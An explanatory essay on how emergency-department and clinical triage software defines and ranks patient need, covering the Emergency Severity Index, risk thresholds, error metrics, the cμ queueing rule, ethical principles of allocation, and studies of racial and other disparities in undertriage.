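# Specifying objectives for AI that allocates scarce clinical attention

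## How does software decide which patient is seen first?

Triage means sorting patients by how soon a clinician should see them. Hospitals and clinics need it because clinical attention, meaning clinicians' time and the beds and monitoring that go with it, is limited. Americans make more than 145 million emergency department visits a year, and in most of these departments a nurse assigns each arriving patient one of the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). Software increasingly recommends the level, and it also helps sort patients in other parts of health care.

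In the emergency department, software ranks arriving patients by predicted urgency. On hospital wards, it ranks inpatients by their risk of deteriorating and alerts staff to those at the top. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the medical-records company Epic, recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. Care-management programmes, in which nurses regularly contact chronically ill people, use software to rank a health plan's members by predicted illness or cost. Clinic software ranks referrals by urgency, or patients by how likely they are to miss an appointment. Inbox software separates urgent messages from refill requests. Messages to physicians through patient portals rose 157% from pre-pandemic levels, according to *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*. Someone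 still has to read and judge each message, and medical assistants or care coordinators typically do so first. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* describes a frequent shortage of such staff at clinics that serve poorer patients.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the current version, the fifth. A nurse using the ESI makes four decisions in order.

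The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, such as a breathing tube, defibrillation or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient is level 1. An urgent brain scan does not qualify, because it is a diagnostic test. The level does not depend on where the patient goes afterwards, so someone with dangerously low blood sugar can be level 1 and then go home.

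Next, a patient is level 2 if the situation is high-risk, meaning the condition could easily get worse or treatment cannot wait. Examples are chest pain that may be a heart attack, signs of a stroke, and fever in a patient on chemotherapy. New confusion, severe pain, or severe distress also leads to level 2, though a high pain score alone does not. For example, a patient with a very painful broken limb can usually wait with ice and painkillers, but a patient in a sickle cell crisis should not wait.

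For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the patient will use before the department can discharge, admit or transfer them. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and a blood test plus an X-ray counts as two. Tablets and crutches don't count as resources, but intravenous drugs do.

The nurse considers vital signs last. If an adult's heart rate is above 100, breathing rate is above 20 or oxygen saturation is below 92%, the nurse must reconsider the patient's level and may raise it to level 2. Earlier editions used the term "danger-zone" for these vital signs, and the current one uses "high-risk".

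The scale therefore bases levels 1 and 2 on urgency and levels 3 to 5 mainly on predicted resource use. This mixture can produce odd results. In one of the handbook's own examples, a healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is level 4 in a department that routinely takes throat cultures, but level 5 in one that treats on the examination alone. Unlike the ESI, the Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales tie each level to how long the patient can wait.

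A patient's triage level decides their place in the queue. It also affects the type of room they get and whether they see a physician, a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant, as the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) explains in *Machine Learning to Improve Patient Triage in the Emergency Department*. High-acuity patients go in at once. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a separate fast track, so they can be treated sooner than patients at level 3, who have higher priority but commonly wait longest.

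A hypothetical 61-year-old woman with diabetes arrives with nausea, fatigue and an ache in her upper abdomen. Her heart rate is 104, her breathing rate is 22, and her oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature are normal. She needs no life-saving intervention. Heart attacks sometimes present as nausea and fatigue without chest pain, and the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to pay particular attention to this possibility in women. A nurse who suspects a heart attack assigns level 2, while one who suspects a stomach bug expects her to need blood tests and intravenous fluids and assigns level 3. Because her heart and breathing rates are over the limit, the second nurse must then reconsider, but may still keep her at level 3. In one of the handbook's worked cases, a patient with abdominal pain and a heart rate of 102 correctly stays at level 3.

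### From old records to a queue

A learned system can reach a level for the same woman without working through the four decisions. Its developers start with records of past visits and keep only what staff knew at triage: age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known illnesses and whether the patient came by ambulance. They label each visit with the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. In *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (2019), Raita, Goto and colleagues used 135,470 adult visits from a US national survey. Their main label was 1 if the patient went directly to intensive care or died in hospital, and 0 otherwise. About 2% of visits were labeled 1. They trained several models on 70% of the visits and tested them on the rest.

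Training adjusts the model to shrink a loss function, a number that grows as the predictions miss the labels. A common choice for yes-or-no labels is the log loss:

L = −(1/n) Σ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here yᵢ is the label of patient i, pᵢ is the predicted probability that the label is 1, and n is the number of patients. A patient who went to intensive care adds 3.5 to the sum if the model predicted a 3% chance, but only 0.7 if it predicted 50%. Among patients with similar records, the loss is lowest when p equals the share whose label was 1. The score therefore estimates how often the label was 1 for similar patients in the hospitals and years the records cover, so training on a different label changes a patient's score even if the records stay the same.

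Triage software can use a patient's estimated risks to recommend a place in the queue. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a study with authors from the vendor, describes a tool that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The tool estimates each patient's risk of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If the risk of critical care or surgery passes a threshold, it recommends triage level 1 or 2. For the remaining patients, the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and can overrule it.

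Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a tool gives the 61-year-old a 3% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of surgery and a 40% chance of admission. If the critical-care threshold for level 2 is 2.5%, the tool recommends level 2 and she goes straight in. Raising the threshold to 4%, with the same record and the same model, changes the recommendation to level 3, and she probably sits in the waiting room.

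### Outcomes, nurses and prompts

Triage systems base their measures of urgency on different sources. Raita and colleagues' models, the tool Levin and colleagues describe, and the ward alert score eCART all learned from what later happened to patients. The version of eCART in *Comparison of early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration and infection* estimates the probability that a patient will be transferred to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die within the next eight hours.

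Other developers train a model to copy nurses. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes KATE, a model trained on 147,052 visits to two US hospitals, with the nurse's ESI level as the label. KATE's vendor, Mednition, paid for the work. The team did not fully trust the nurses' levels, so clinicians reviewed 19,652 records on which the model and the nurse disagreed, and changed the level in 11,682. Training on the corrected levels made KATE noticeably more accurate on a separate test set that clinicians had graded, especially for level 2.

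However, this correction can miss errors that nurses make repeatedly. If nurses regularly underrate some kind of patient, a model trained on their levels will tend to underrate that patient too. The model's level then matches the nurse's, so nobody reviews the record and the error stays in the training data. The model can also learn from levels that reflect how crowded the department was. The Emergency Nurses Association describes nurses who assign levels according to the beds available, and colleagues who press them to downgrade patients. It tells nurses to avoid both practices.

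To use a general language model for triage, a hospital or researcher supplies the patient's details and an instruction, but no triage labels. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) prompts the model to act as an experienced triage nurse and give an ESI level. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues asked six models for a level, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They first supplied the complete record, then a nurse-patient conversation in growing portions, which is closer to what a triage nurse has to work with. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), the model compares patients two at a time, and these comparisons produce a ranking.

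Nobody writes a loss function for triage in these cases, so what the model treats as urgent depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt. Testing still relies on the nurse's judgement, because both *Locally Deployable Small Language Models* and *Can LLMs Rank?* take the recorded ESI level as the correct answer. The kinds of system can also overlap. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models* went on to fine-tune eight small language models, which means training them further on recorded cases, so that they too learned to imitate nurses.

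### Counting the mistakes

Undertriage means giving a patient a lower priority than their condition warranted, and overtriage means giving a higher one. To count either, researchers need a reference standard, an after-the-fact definition of the right priority. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) based its standard on the care patients later received. A level 3 patient counted as undertriaged if they later needed a listed critical intervention, such as invasive ventilation. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as overtriaged if they used fewer than two resources. By this standard, nurses mistriaged about a third of 5.3 million visits, mostly by overtriage.

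Raita and colleagues used a simpler standard, intensive care or death. Their neural network produced these counts on the visits they had kept for testing:

| | Intensive care or death | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 657 | 9,641 | 10,298 |
| Not flagged | 166 | 30,177 | 30,343 |
| Total | 823 | 39,818 | 40,641 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, here 657 of 823, or 80%. The other 166 were undertriaged. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model did not flag, here 76%. The 9,641 patients it flagged in error were overtriaged. The 166 undertriaged patients are 20% of the critically ill but only 0.4% of all visits, so the denominator of any published undertriage rate is worth checking.

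Because these counts change with the threshold, researchers often also report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 for the neural network and 0.74 for the ESI level alone.

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of the flagged patients, 6.4% had the outcome. If their predicted risks averaged about 6%, the model was well calibrated for them as a group. If the average was 13%, it overstated their risk about twofold, though its ranking and AUC could be the same as a well-calibrated model's. Researchers can check calibration by sorting patients into bands of predicted risk and comparing expected with actual cases, as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test does. *Prediction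 of Critical Care Outcome for Adult Patients Presenting to Emergency Department* applies this test to a triage model. Good calibration overall can hide poor calibration within groups. A model that overstates men's risk and understates women's may be right on average but will still rank women too low.

### Who sets the objective

An objective specification is the full statement of what a system optimises. The arrangement below is common, but it varies between products and hospitals.

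| Part | Example in emergency triage | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Clinical need | Vendor or hospital, often without writing it down |
| Label | Intensive care or death | Vendor, from what the records contain |
| Population | Adults with complete triage records | Data availability |
| Time horizon | The next eight hours, or the whole hospital stay | Vendor |
| Costs of error | How many false alarms one missed patient is worth | Vendor in the loss function, either party in the threshold |
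| Constraints | The nurse can overrule the software | Hospital |
| Queue rule | Cut-offs for the five levels; who goes to the fast track | Vendor for the cut-offs, hospital for the fast track |

The table lists the target first, and people disagree about what "need" means. For the choices below it, a hospital that buys a product often accepts the vendor's decisions. Epic trained its deterioration index on death, transfer to intensive care and resuscitation, but has not published the model's structure or training procedure. A large health system can make these choices itself. Kaiser Permanente Northern California set out to build its own triage models, and its researchers chose to predict critical illness, hospital admission and suitability for the fast track, as AHRQ reports.

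The available data limit how triage software can be built and tested. Specialist consultations count as a resource in the ESI, but Sax and colleagues had to leave them out of their reference standard because the hospitals did not record them consistently. Raita and colleagues began with 209,800 visits and dropped 67,674 for missing information and another 6,350 because the patient had left before being seen or against medical advice. Some of those who left had presumably given up waiting, so the training data omit patients who were poorly served by the previous queue.

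The alert threshold also affects how much warning staff get. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares ward scores across 362,926 patient encounters. At the high-risk threshold, the median notice before a patient deteriorated was 1 hour with the Epic index, 11 hours with eCART, and 8 hours with NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer.

Every threshold implies a view about the costs of error, even if nobody has stated one. Flagging a patient with risk p is worthwhile when p times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The break-even threshold t is therefore

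t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Setting the threshold at 2.5% means counting one missed patient as equal to 39 false alarms. At 4%, one missed patient equals 24 false alarms, and the 61-year-old with the 3% risk goes to the waiting room because that risk is now below the threshold.

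## What should count as clinical need in a queue?

Hospitals generally aim to see patients in order of need, but people mean different things by need: how ill a patient is now, how likely a bad outcome is, how much treatment would help, or how much worse the patient will get by waiting. Medical facts alone cannot settle which of these should decide the order. Clinicians can establish a patient's prognosis, for example, but whether it should count for more than present suffering is an ethical question. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, argue that no criterion of "medical need" is free of values.

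How we define clinical need can make a large difference. Suppose three patients arrive together and one clinician is free. Patient A has a 10% risk of dying if treated immediately, which rises by 0.5 percentage points for each hour of waiting, and needs 60 minutes of the clinician's time. Patient B's risk starts at 3% and rises by 2 points an hour, and B needs 20 minutes. Patient C has the lowest starting risk, which rises by 0.2 points an hour, and needs 5 minutes.

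### The sickest first

The French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey treated the most dangerously wounded soldiers first, whatever their rank. In *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) takes Larrey's practice as the model for triage and holds that sorting patients is legitimate only to the extent that it follows need.

Many people feel that the sickest should come first. Persad and colleagues connect this intuition with the "rule of rescue", the duty people feel to save someone who is about to die. Putting the sickest first also has a practical advantage, because staff can see and measure much of a patient's present condition, while the other meanings of need all require a forecast. *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (Moskop and Iserson, 2007) cites the ethicist Robert Veatch's view that the public is likely to favour the sickest, whereas health professionals tend to favour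 saving the most lives.

The main difficulty in defining clinical need is that it differs from illness. Culyer (2001), in *Equity*, points out that even a very ill person doesn't need a treatment that would do nothing for them. A dying patient may urgently need pain relief but not an intensive care bed.

Persad and colleagues would not use sickest-first allocation at all. They argue that if a donated liver goes to whoever is most ill today, a healthier patient with progressive liver disease may end up worse off when their own liver fails. The rule also rewards manipulation, and some transplant centres have temporarily altered or misreported their patients' condition to get them organs.

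These objections are weaker in a waiting room. Persad and colleagues were writing about organs and other life-saving interventions that stay scarce, so that giving one to a patient means denying it to another. Scarcity in an emergency department is usually temporary, because nearly everyone who stays is eventually treated, and Persad and colleagues list temporary scarcity as a setting where sickest-first makes sense. They add that even then, the patient who waits may not get a second chance. They have in mind patients like Patient B, whose risk is low but climbing fast.

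### Risk of a bad outcome

Ranking by present severity misses people who look fairly well but are in danger, such as a 61-year-old whose nausea may be caused by a heart attack. Ranking by risk can catch them, and models trained on patient outcomes already produce risk scores.

A patient's risk depends on the care they get. Suppose a condition kills 30% of patients without treatment and 1% with it. Hospitals treat nearly everyone with the condition, so their records show a death rate of about 1%. A model trained on those records will rank these patients low because treatment works so well, but a nurse who considers what would happen without treatment will rank them near the top.

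A patient may have a high risk that no clinician can reduce. A patient with advanced cancer and a patient with a treatable internal bleed might both have a 10% chance of dying in hospital, but an hour's wait matters far more for the second. Ranking by risk treats them the same because it doesn't consider how much of each patient's risk a clinician could remove by starting sooner.

### Capacity to benefit

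Culyer treats care as a means to health, so a person can need care only if they have a capacity to benefit from it. This capacity is the difference between the person's predicted health with care and without it over the same period. Comparing health before and after treatment would give the wrong answer, because without treatment some patients would have recovered anyway and others would have got worse. Culyer defines the amount of need as the spending required to exhaust that capacity. Two patients can therefore have equal needs even if one would gain much more health from care.

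This approach keeps clinicians from spending scarce time where it achieves nothing, but it can favour people who are already better off or who happen to have a more treatable disease. Culyer imagines two equally ill patients whose treatments would cost the same. One can recover fully, while the other can improve only modestly. If there is too little money to treat both in full, splitting it equally leaves the first patient healthier, and allocating it by capacity to benefit would widen the gap.

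Culyer and Wagstaff (1992), in *Need, equity and equality in health and health care*, tested several principles, including equal spending per person and spending in proportion to need, to initial health or to capacity to benefit. They found that only the goal of equal health avoided anomalies and inequities. Culyer later concluded that health services should meet needs in whatever way most reduces inequality in health. That advice is meant for people who divide budgets between programmes, and a triage nurse with two minutes per patient is unlikely to be able to apply it.

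Herlitz (2016), in *Indeterminacy and the principle of need*, argues that need must combine ill health with capacity to benefit. If two patients would gain equally from treatment but one is much more ill, the more ill patient surely has the greater need. But the two factors are hard to combine. Herlitz describes one patient with a spinal injury that treatment would cure completely, and another with severe schizophrenia that treatment would only ease. Suppose the best available formula scores their needs as exactly equal. If the first patient also had a bruised shoulder, the formula would put that patient ahead. It seems wrong for a bruise to determine whose need is greater, so Herlitz concludes that some pairs of needs have no precise ranking.

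Triage software will rank two patients even when their needs are roughly tied, because their scores almost always differ at some decimal place. Herlitz considers three responses to such ties: adding further principles, imposing a ranking, or leaving the choice to the decision maker. A tool that outputs a single numbered list imposes a ranking, while one that shows a nurse that two patients are roughly tied leaves the choice to the nurse.

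Hope, Østerdal and Hasman (2010), in *An inquiry into the principles of needs-based allocation of health care*, add that a usable principle of need has to account for uncertain prognoses and specify how the degree of need and the cost of meeting it together determine priority. In a queue, much of what it takes to meet one patient's need is clinician time that other patients are waiting for.

### Harm of delay

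Culyer compares care with no care, but the choice in a waiting room is usually between care now and care later. The more relevant quantity is therefore the harm of delay, which is how much a patient's expected outcome worsens per unit of time spent waiting. Patient A's harm of delay is 0.5 points an hour, and B's is 2.

The case for this meaning of need is that changing the order of a queue changes only how long each person waits. A has a 10% risk even if A goes first. The triage nurse can affect only the extra risk that A, B and C pick up while they wait.

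The harm of delay is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both treated at once and treated an hour later. Researchers have to estimate it, for example by comparing similar patients who waited different lengths of time. The estimate also depends on which harms count. Someone in a sickle cell crisis may face little added risk of death from an hour's wait, but the hour is agonising. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) places that patient at level 2, whereas a queue that counted only deaths would place them near the back.

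Harm of delay also doesn't suit every kind of scarcity. A care-management programme with 200 places may never call the person ranked 201st. When the choice is between care and no care, rather than earlier and later care, capacity to benefit is the better guide. Moskop and Iserson make a similar distinction between routine emergency triage, which gives priority to the most urgent patients, and triage after a massive disaster, when clinicians cannot save everyone and may aim to save as many as possible.

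### The cμ rule

The best order depends on both the harm of delay and how long each patient keeps others waiting. If the clinician treats A first, B waits an hour and B's risk rises by 2 points. If the clinician treats B first, A waits 20 minutes and A's risk rises by about 0.17 points. Treating A, the higher-risk patient, first therefore adds about twelve times as much risk.

Operations researchers have a general solution for ordering a queue, called the cμ rule. Here c is the harm a patient suffers per hour of delay, and μ is the service rate, the number of patients of that kind the clinician could treat in an hour. When harm grows linearly with waiting time, the clinician minimises total harm by seeing patients in descending order of c × μ.

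The proof compares two neighbours in the queue, i and j, whose treatments take sᵢ and sⱼ hours. Treating i first makes j wait sᵢ longer, which costs cⱼsᵢ. Treating j first costs cᵢsⱼ. So i should go first if

cⱼsᵢ < cᵢsⱼ, or equivalently cᵢμᵢ > cⱼμⱼ, since μ = 1/s.

Swapping two neighbours in the queue doesn't change anyone else's wait, so any order that breaks the rule contains a neighbouring pair whose swap would reduce total harm.

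| Patient | Risk if treated now | Added risk per hour (c) | Time needed | Patients per hour (μ) | c × μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5 points | 60 min | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3% | 2 points | 20 min | 3 | 6 |
| C | Lowest | 0.2 points | 5 min | 12 | 2.4 |

The rule gives the order B, C, A, which adds 0.28 points of risk across the three patients. The order A, B, C adds 2.27 points. Over 100 identical queues, the difference would be about two deaths.

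The calculation doesn't use the patients' current risks. A would go last whether A's risk was 10% or 60%, as long as that risk rose by 0.5 points an hour. But the order does depend heavily on the service rate, μ. If a designer kept μ but treated every patient's delay as equally harmful, the quickest patients to treat would go first, so the order would be C, B, A.

### When the rule holds

The example is the simplest case, with everyone already present and treatment times known. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) traces this version to Smith and credits Cox and Smith with extending it to patients, or jobs, that arrive at random. *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern statement that assumes a single server, random arrivals at a steady average rate, exponentially distributed treatment times, and a constant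 cost of delay for each class. It also assumes that the server can interrupt one job to start another. Clinicians can sometimes do this, but some tasks, such as stitching a wound, can't be left half finished.

The assumption that waiting harms patients at a constant rate is the least realistic, because many deteriorate faster the longer they wait. Van Mieghem's generalised rule replaces c with the rate at which harm is growing, given how long the patient has already waited. The rule is close to optimal when a service runs near full capacity, as emergency departments often do.

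The generalised rule can do badly with deadlines, though. In an example from Li and colleagues, delaying some jobs does no harm until a deadline and a great deal afterwards, so the rule gives them priority only once they are late. A patient whose drug works only within a few hours of the first symptoms is in much the same position. Li and colleagues' alternative uses the average harm from delay over a period ahead, and the period is longer when the system is busier.

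The cμ rule can also cause problems when there are several clinicians. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) considers servers that work at different speeds on different kinds of job. Fixed cμ priorities can make such a system unstable even at arrival rates it could handle under another rule.

Finally, the rule requires knowing c and μ, which means a model or a nurse has to predict each patient's type. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) shows that treating such predictions as certain leads to a worse order. The paper's rule instead uses the classifier's known error rates to average over the types each job might be. The paper tests this rule on reviewing online comments, but the same reasoning applies to patients. Suppose one in ten patients who look like C is really like B. The average added risk for the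 group is then 0.38 points an hour and the average treatment takes 6.5 minutes, so a patient who looks like C should score 3.5 instead of 2.4.

### Should C go ahead of A?

Few people would object to B going first, but many would object to C going ahead of A, who is far more likely to die. In the rule's favour, treating C first takes five minutes and adds only 0.04 points to A's risk, while making C wait behind A would add 0.2 points to C's. But if another patient like C arrived every five minutes, the rule would put each of them ahead of A, and the clinician would never reach A, whose score stays at 0.5 however long the wait.

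Moskop and Iserson discuss three relevant principles of justice. The principle of utility is to do the most good overall, which supports the order B, C, A. They think it may be the most compelling justification for triage, but note that it allows bad outcomes for some people in return for larger benefits to others.

The philosopher John Taurek objected to adding up benefits across people. In his example, one person needs the whole supply of a drug to survive and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would give all six an equal chance, perhaps by tossing a coin. Patient A is a little like the person who needs the whole supply, since A's hour would be enough for twelve patients like C. However, Taurek's six people all face the same loss, while A and C face different ones. Moskop and Iserson suggest that a triage system built on equal chances would presumably be first-come, first-served.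 That is unfair in its own way because, as Persad and colleagues point out, it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and have no job or children to keep them from queueing.

The third principle comes from John Rawls, who argued that social institutions should do as much as possible for the worst off. Rawls did not apply it to health care, and scholars who have done so disagree about what follows. Gerald Winslow argued that people would want the lowest chance of dying if they did not know which patient they would be. In this example they would choose the order B, C, A, as a utilitarian would. Moskop and Iserson reply that the worst off are arguably the patients most likely to die. If A always came first for that reason, B would again wait an hour, which is 2 points worse.

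A less drastic answer is to give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If the system multiplies A's score by anything between 4.8 and 12, A moves ahead of C but stays behind B. The order B, A, C adds 0.43 points of risk, compared with 0.28 for the unweighted rule. Putting A ahead of C therefore increases risk by about 0.16 points, and a hospital can debate whether that increase is acceptable.

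Another answer is a maximum wait. If A must start treatment within 20 minutes, the order is again B, A, C. It also protects patients at the bottom of the list, whom extra weight for severity would push down further. Van Mieghem later proposed building such limits into the generalised cμ rule by using delay costs that rise steeply as the limit approaches. However, no ordering can meet every limit if patients keep arriving faster than staff can treat them, and a limit that managers enforce as a target can distort priorities in other ways.

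A fast track can also avoid the conflict by giving patients like C their own clinician. This helps A only if that clinician would not otherwise have been treating patients like A.

### What to decide before choosing a label

A hospital or vendor should first state which outcomes count, over what period, and how to weigh death against disability or pain. The outcomes need not be medical, since some military triage systems treat lightly wounded soldiers first so that they can return to combat. The hospital or vendor should then state which options the system compares. For a waiting room, the system will usually compare care now with care later, and for a programme with a fixed number of places, it will compare care with no care.

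The specification should also state whether a patient's treatment time affects their place in the queue, and whether the system considers only the patients now waiting or also those likely to arrive soon. If worse-off patients get extra weight, someone has to define "worse off" and choose the weight. The specification should also include any maximum wait and what staff should do when they cannot meet it.

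A developer who starts by choosing a label makes most of these decisions unintentionally. Training a model to predict "intensive care or death" and ranking patients by its score defines need as the risk of those outcomes under the care that past patients received. This ranking gives pain no weight, ignores how long treatment takes, and puts A ahead of B.

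## Whom do existing triage scales undertriage?

Nurses assign some patients the wrong triage level, and these errors carry over into software because some models learn from nurses' levels and many tests treat those levels as correct. Researchers have studied millions of nurse-triaged visits, but nobody can observe need directly. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, point out that urgency has no generally accepted reference standard, so each study uses a measurable substitute. Some of the disagreements below come from the choice of substitute.

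### Five million visits in California

The largest study, by Sax and colleagues, covers 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California from 2016 to 2020. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on a list of drugs, procedures and other events that indicate serious illness, and ranked them in four tiers. The top tier is a life-saving intervention, such as invasive ventilation, within an hour of arrival. The second tier includes the same interventions later in the stay, along with treatments such as non-invasive ventilation and certain critical drugs. A program then compared each patient's ESI level with the events that followed.

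| Level the nurse gave | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | Fewer than two types of resource and no intervention from the top two tiers |
| 2 | A top-tier intervention | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | An intervention from the top two tiers | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | Any listed intervention, admission, or more than one type of resource | No resources |
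| 5 | Any listed intervention, admission, or any resource | (not possible) |

Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's verdict agreed with it 96% of the time.

By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. About two-thirds of the undertriage may not matter much clinically, for example when a level 5 patient turned out to need one blood test. The other third, 57,794 visits, is more worrying because most of these patients were placed at level 3 or 4 and then needed an intervention from the top two tiers. Nurses had placed 65.9% of all patients who needed such an intervention at level 1 or 2, so about one in three of these critically ill patients started at levels 3 to 5. They included stroke patients placed at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

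The ESI performed better in other studies. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 of them, with 510,777 patients, and found a sensitivity of about 82% both for death soon after triage and for admission to intensive care. Sensitivity for death ranged from 46% to 100% across individual studies. Part of the gap with Kaiser arises because Sax and colleagues also counted people who needed critical drugs but neither died nor went to intensive care. Part of it may come from how readily nurses use the top levels. Kaiser's nurses placed 18% of visits at level 1 or 2, compared with 39% at a Boston teaching hospital, where nurses missed only 12% of patients who died or soon went to intensive care. A department can always miss fewer patients by assigning more of them to the top levels, but those levels then give each patient less priority.

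In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, a follow-up on almost exactly the same Kaiser visits, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) found that undertriaged high-acuity patients waited an average of only 8 minutes longer for care than high-acuity patients whom nurses had triaged correctly. That average could still include dangerous delays for a few patients if most had no delay.

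The 2023 study also estimated who was more likely to be on the wrong end of these errors, adjusting for vital signs, hospital, chronic illness and other factors:

| Patients | Compared with | Relative risk of undertriage |
|---|---|---|
| Black | White | 1.18 |
| Women | Men | 0.81 |
| On insulin or sulfonylureas (tablets that lower blood sugar) | Not on them | 1.30 |
| In intensive care within the past 30 days | Not | 1.37 |
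| Heavy burden of chronic illness | Light burden | 1.22 |
| Not members of Kaiser's health plan | Members | 1.15 |
| Aged 80 or over | Aged 18 to 29 | 0.66 |

Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of visits by Black patients and 3.1% of visits by White patients. Black men had a 41% higher risk of undertriage than White women, the widest gap Sax and colleagues report. Hispanic and Asian patients had about the same adjusted risk as White patients.

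Low blood sugar probably explains the result for insulin. Among level 3 patients counted as undertriaged because they received a critical drug, half had received concentrated glucose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea. Some presumably arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse missed. Others may have had normal blood sugar at triage that fell while they waited for hours without food. The records don't distinguish the two groups, but an earlier glucose check or a meal could have helped both. Sax and colleagues suggest that a flag for such medicines, or for a recent stay in intensive care, would help the nurse, who has little time to read a patient's history.

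All of this concerns version 4 of the ESI. The current version has clearer wording at the decision points and a new section on bias. These changes may have helped, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test. The four decisions still leave a lot to the nurse's judgement, and undertriage rates varied threefold between Kaiser's hospitals even though they all used the same scale.

### Race and the benefit of the doubt

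Several studies compare the triage levels that similar patients receive, without assessing who was really ill. *Non-white patients assigned less severe triage scores* (Solomon, 2023) covered 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments for five common complaints, and reported that White patients tended to get more urgent levels.

*Investigating racial disparities within an emergency department rapid-triage system* uses tighter matching. It matched 5,151 visits by Black patients to one hospital in St. Paul, Minnesota, with 7,179 by White patients on sex, age band, type of insurance, main complaint, approximate arrival time and whether any vital sign was abnormal. Nurses gave level 3 or higher to 59.8% of the Black patients and 67.0% of the White patients. They also sent more of the Black patients to the fast track, where physician assistants and nurse practitioners provide most of the care.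 As a result, the Black patients reached a bed about three minutes sooner, so waiting time alone would have suggested that they were slightly better off.

However, matching on "any abnormal vital sign" is crude. Heart rates of 102 and 150 fall in the same category, and two patients with "abdominal pain" can look very different to the triage nurse.

Romero Milà and colleagues (2026) wrote the ESI rules as a computer program and used it in comparing matched patients from 1.4 million visits to four departments. The disparities appeared mainly among patients whom the rules rated lower risk.

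One possible explanation for this pattern is that some patients get the benefit of the doubt. When a patient's record clearly meets the criteria for level 2, the nurse has little discretion, and patients from different groups fare much the same. When it doesn't, the nurse can still move the patient up on a hunch, perhaps because the patient looks worse than the numbers or describes the pain in a way that sounds like something serious. If nurses act on such hunches more readily for some groups than for others, the rest end up lower in the queue even though nobody has broken a rule or ignored an obvious emergency.

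This reading fits the St. Paul result, which concerns the line between levels 3 and 4. If it is right, a hospital could close the gap by making every nurse follow the rules exactly, but some of the nurses' hunches are correct, and the patients who had benefited from them would then wait longer. However, fair nurses could produce the same pattern if patients in one group more often looked unwell in ways nobody recorded, because the coded rules use only recorded information.

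An experiment can remove that objection by holding the illness fixed. For *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026), researchers filmed three versions of each of four triage cases, with a White, a Black or a Hispanic actor, and took the correct triage levels from the ESI handbook. Each of 191 nurses from five departments saw one randomly assigned version of each case. The nurses undertriaged 18% of the cases with a White actor, 22% with a Black actor and 24% with a Hispanic actor. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic as for White actors, with a confidence interval from 1.002 to 2.82. For Black actors the ratio was 1.53, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.56.

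The differences are in the same direction as those in the hospital records, but one is barely statistically significant and the other is not. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, and nurses answering a survey are under less pressure than nurses with a full waiting room. A larger version of this experiment would be more useful than another million records.

### Children and language

Nurses seem to find children harder to triage than adults. A companion study, *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), applied a similar automated method to more than a million children's visits in the same Californian system. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*, nurses triaged 34.1% of these visits correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

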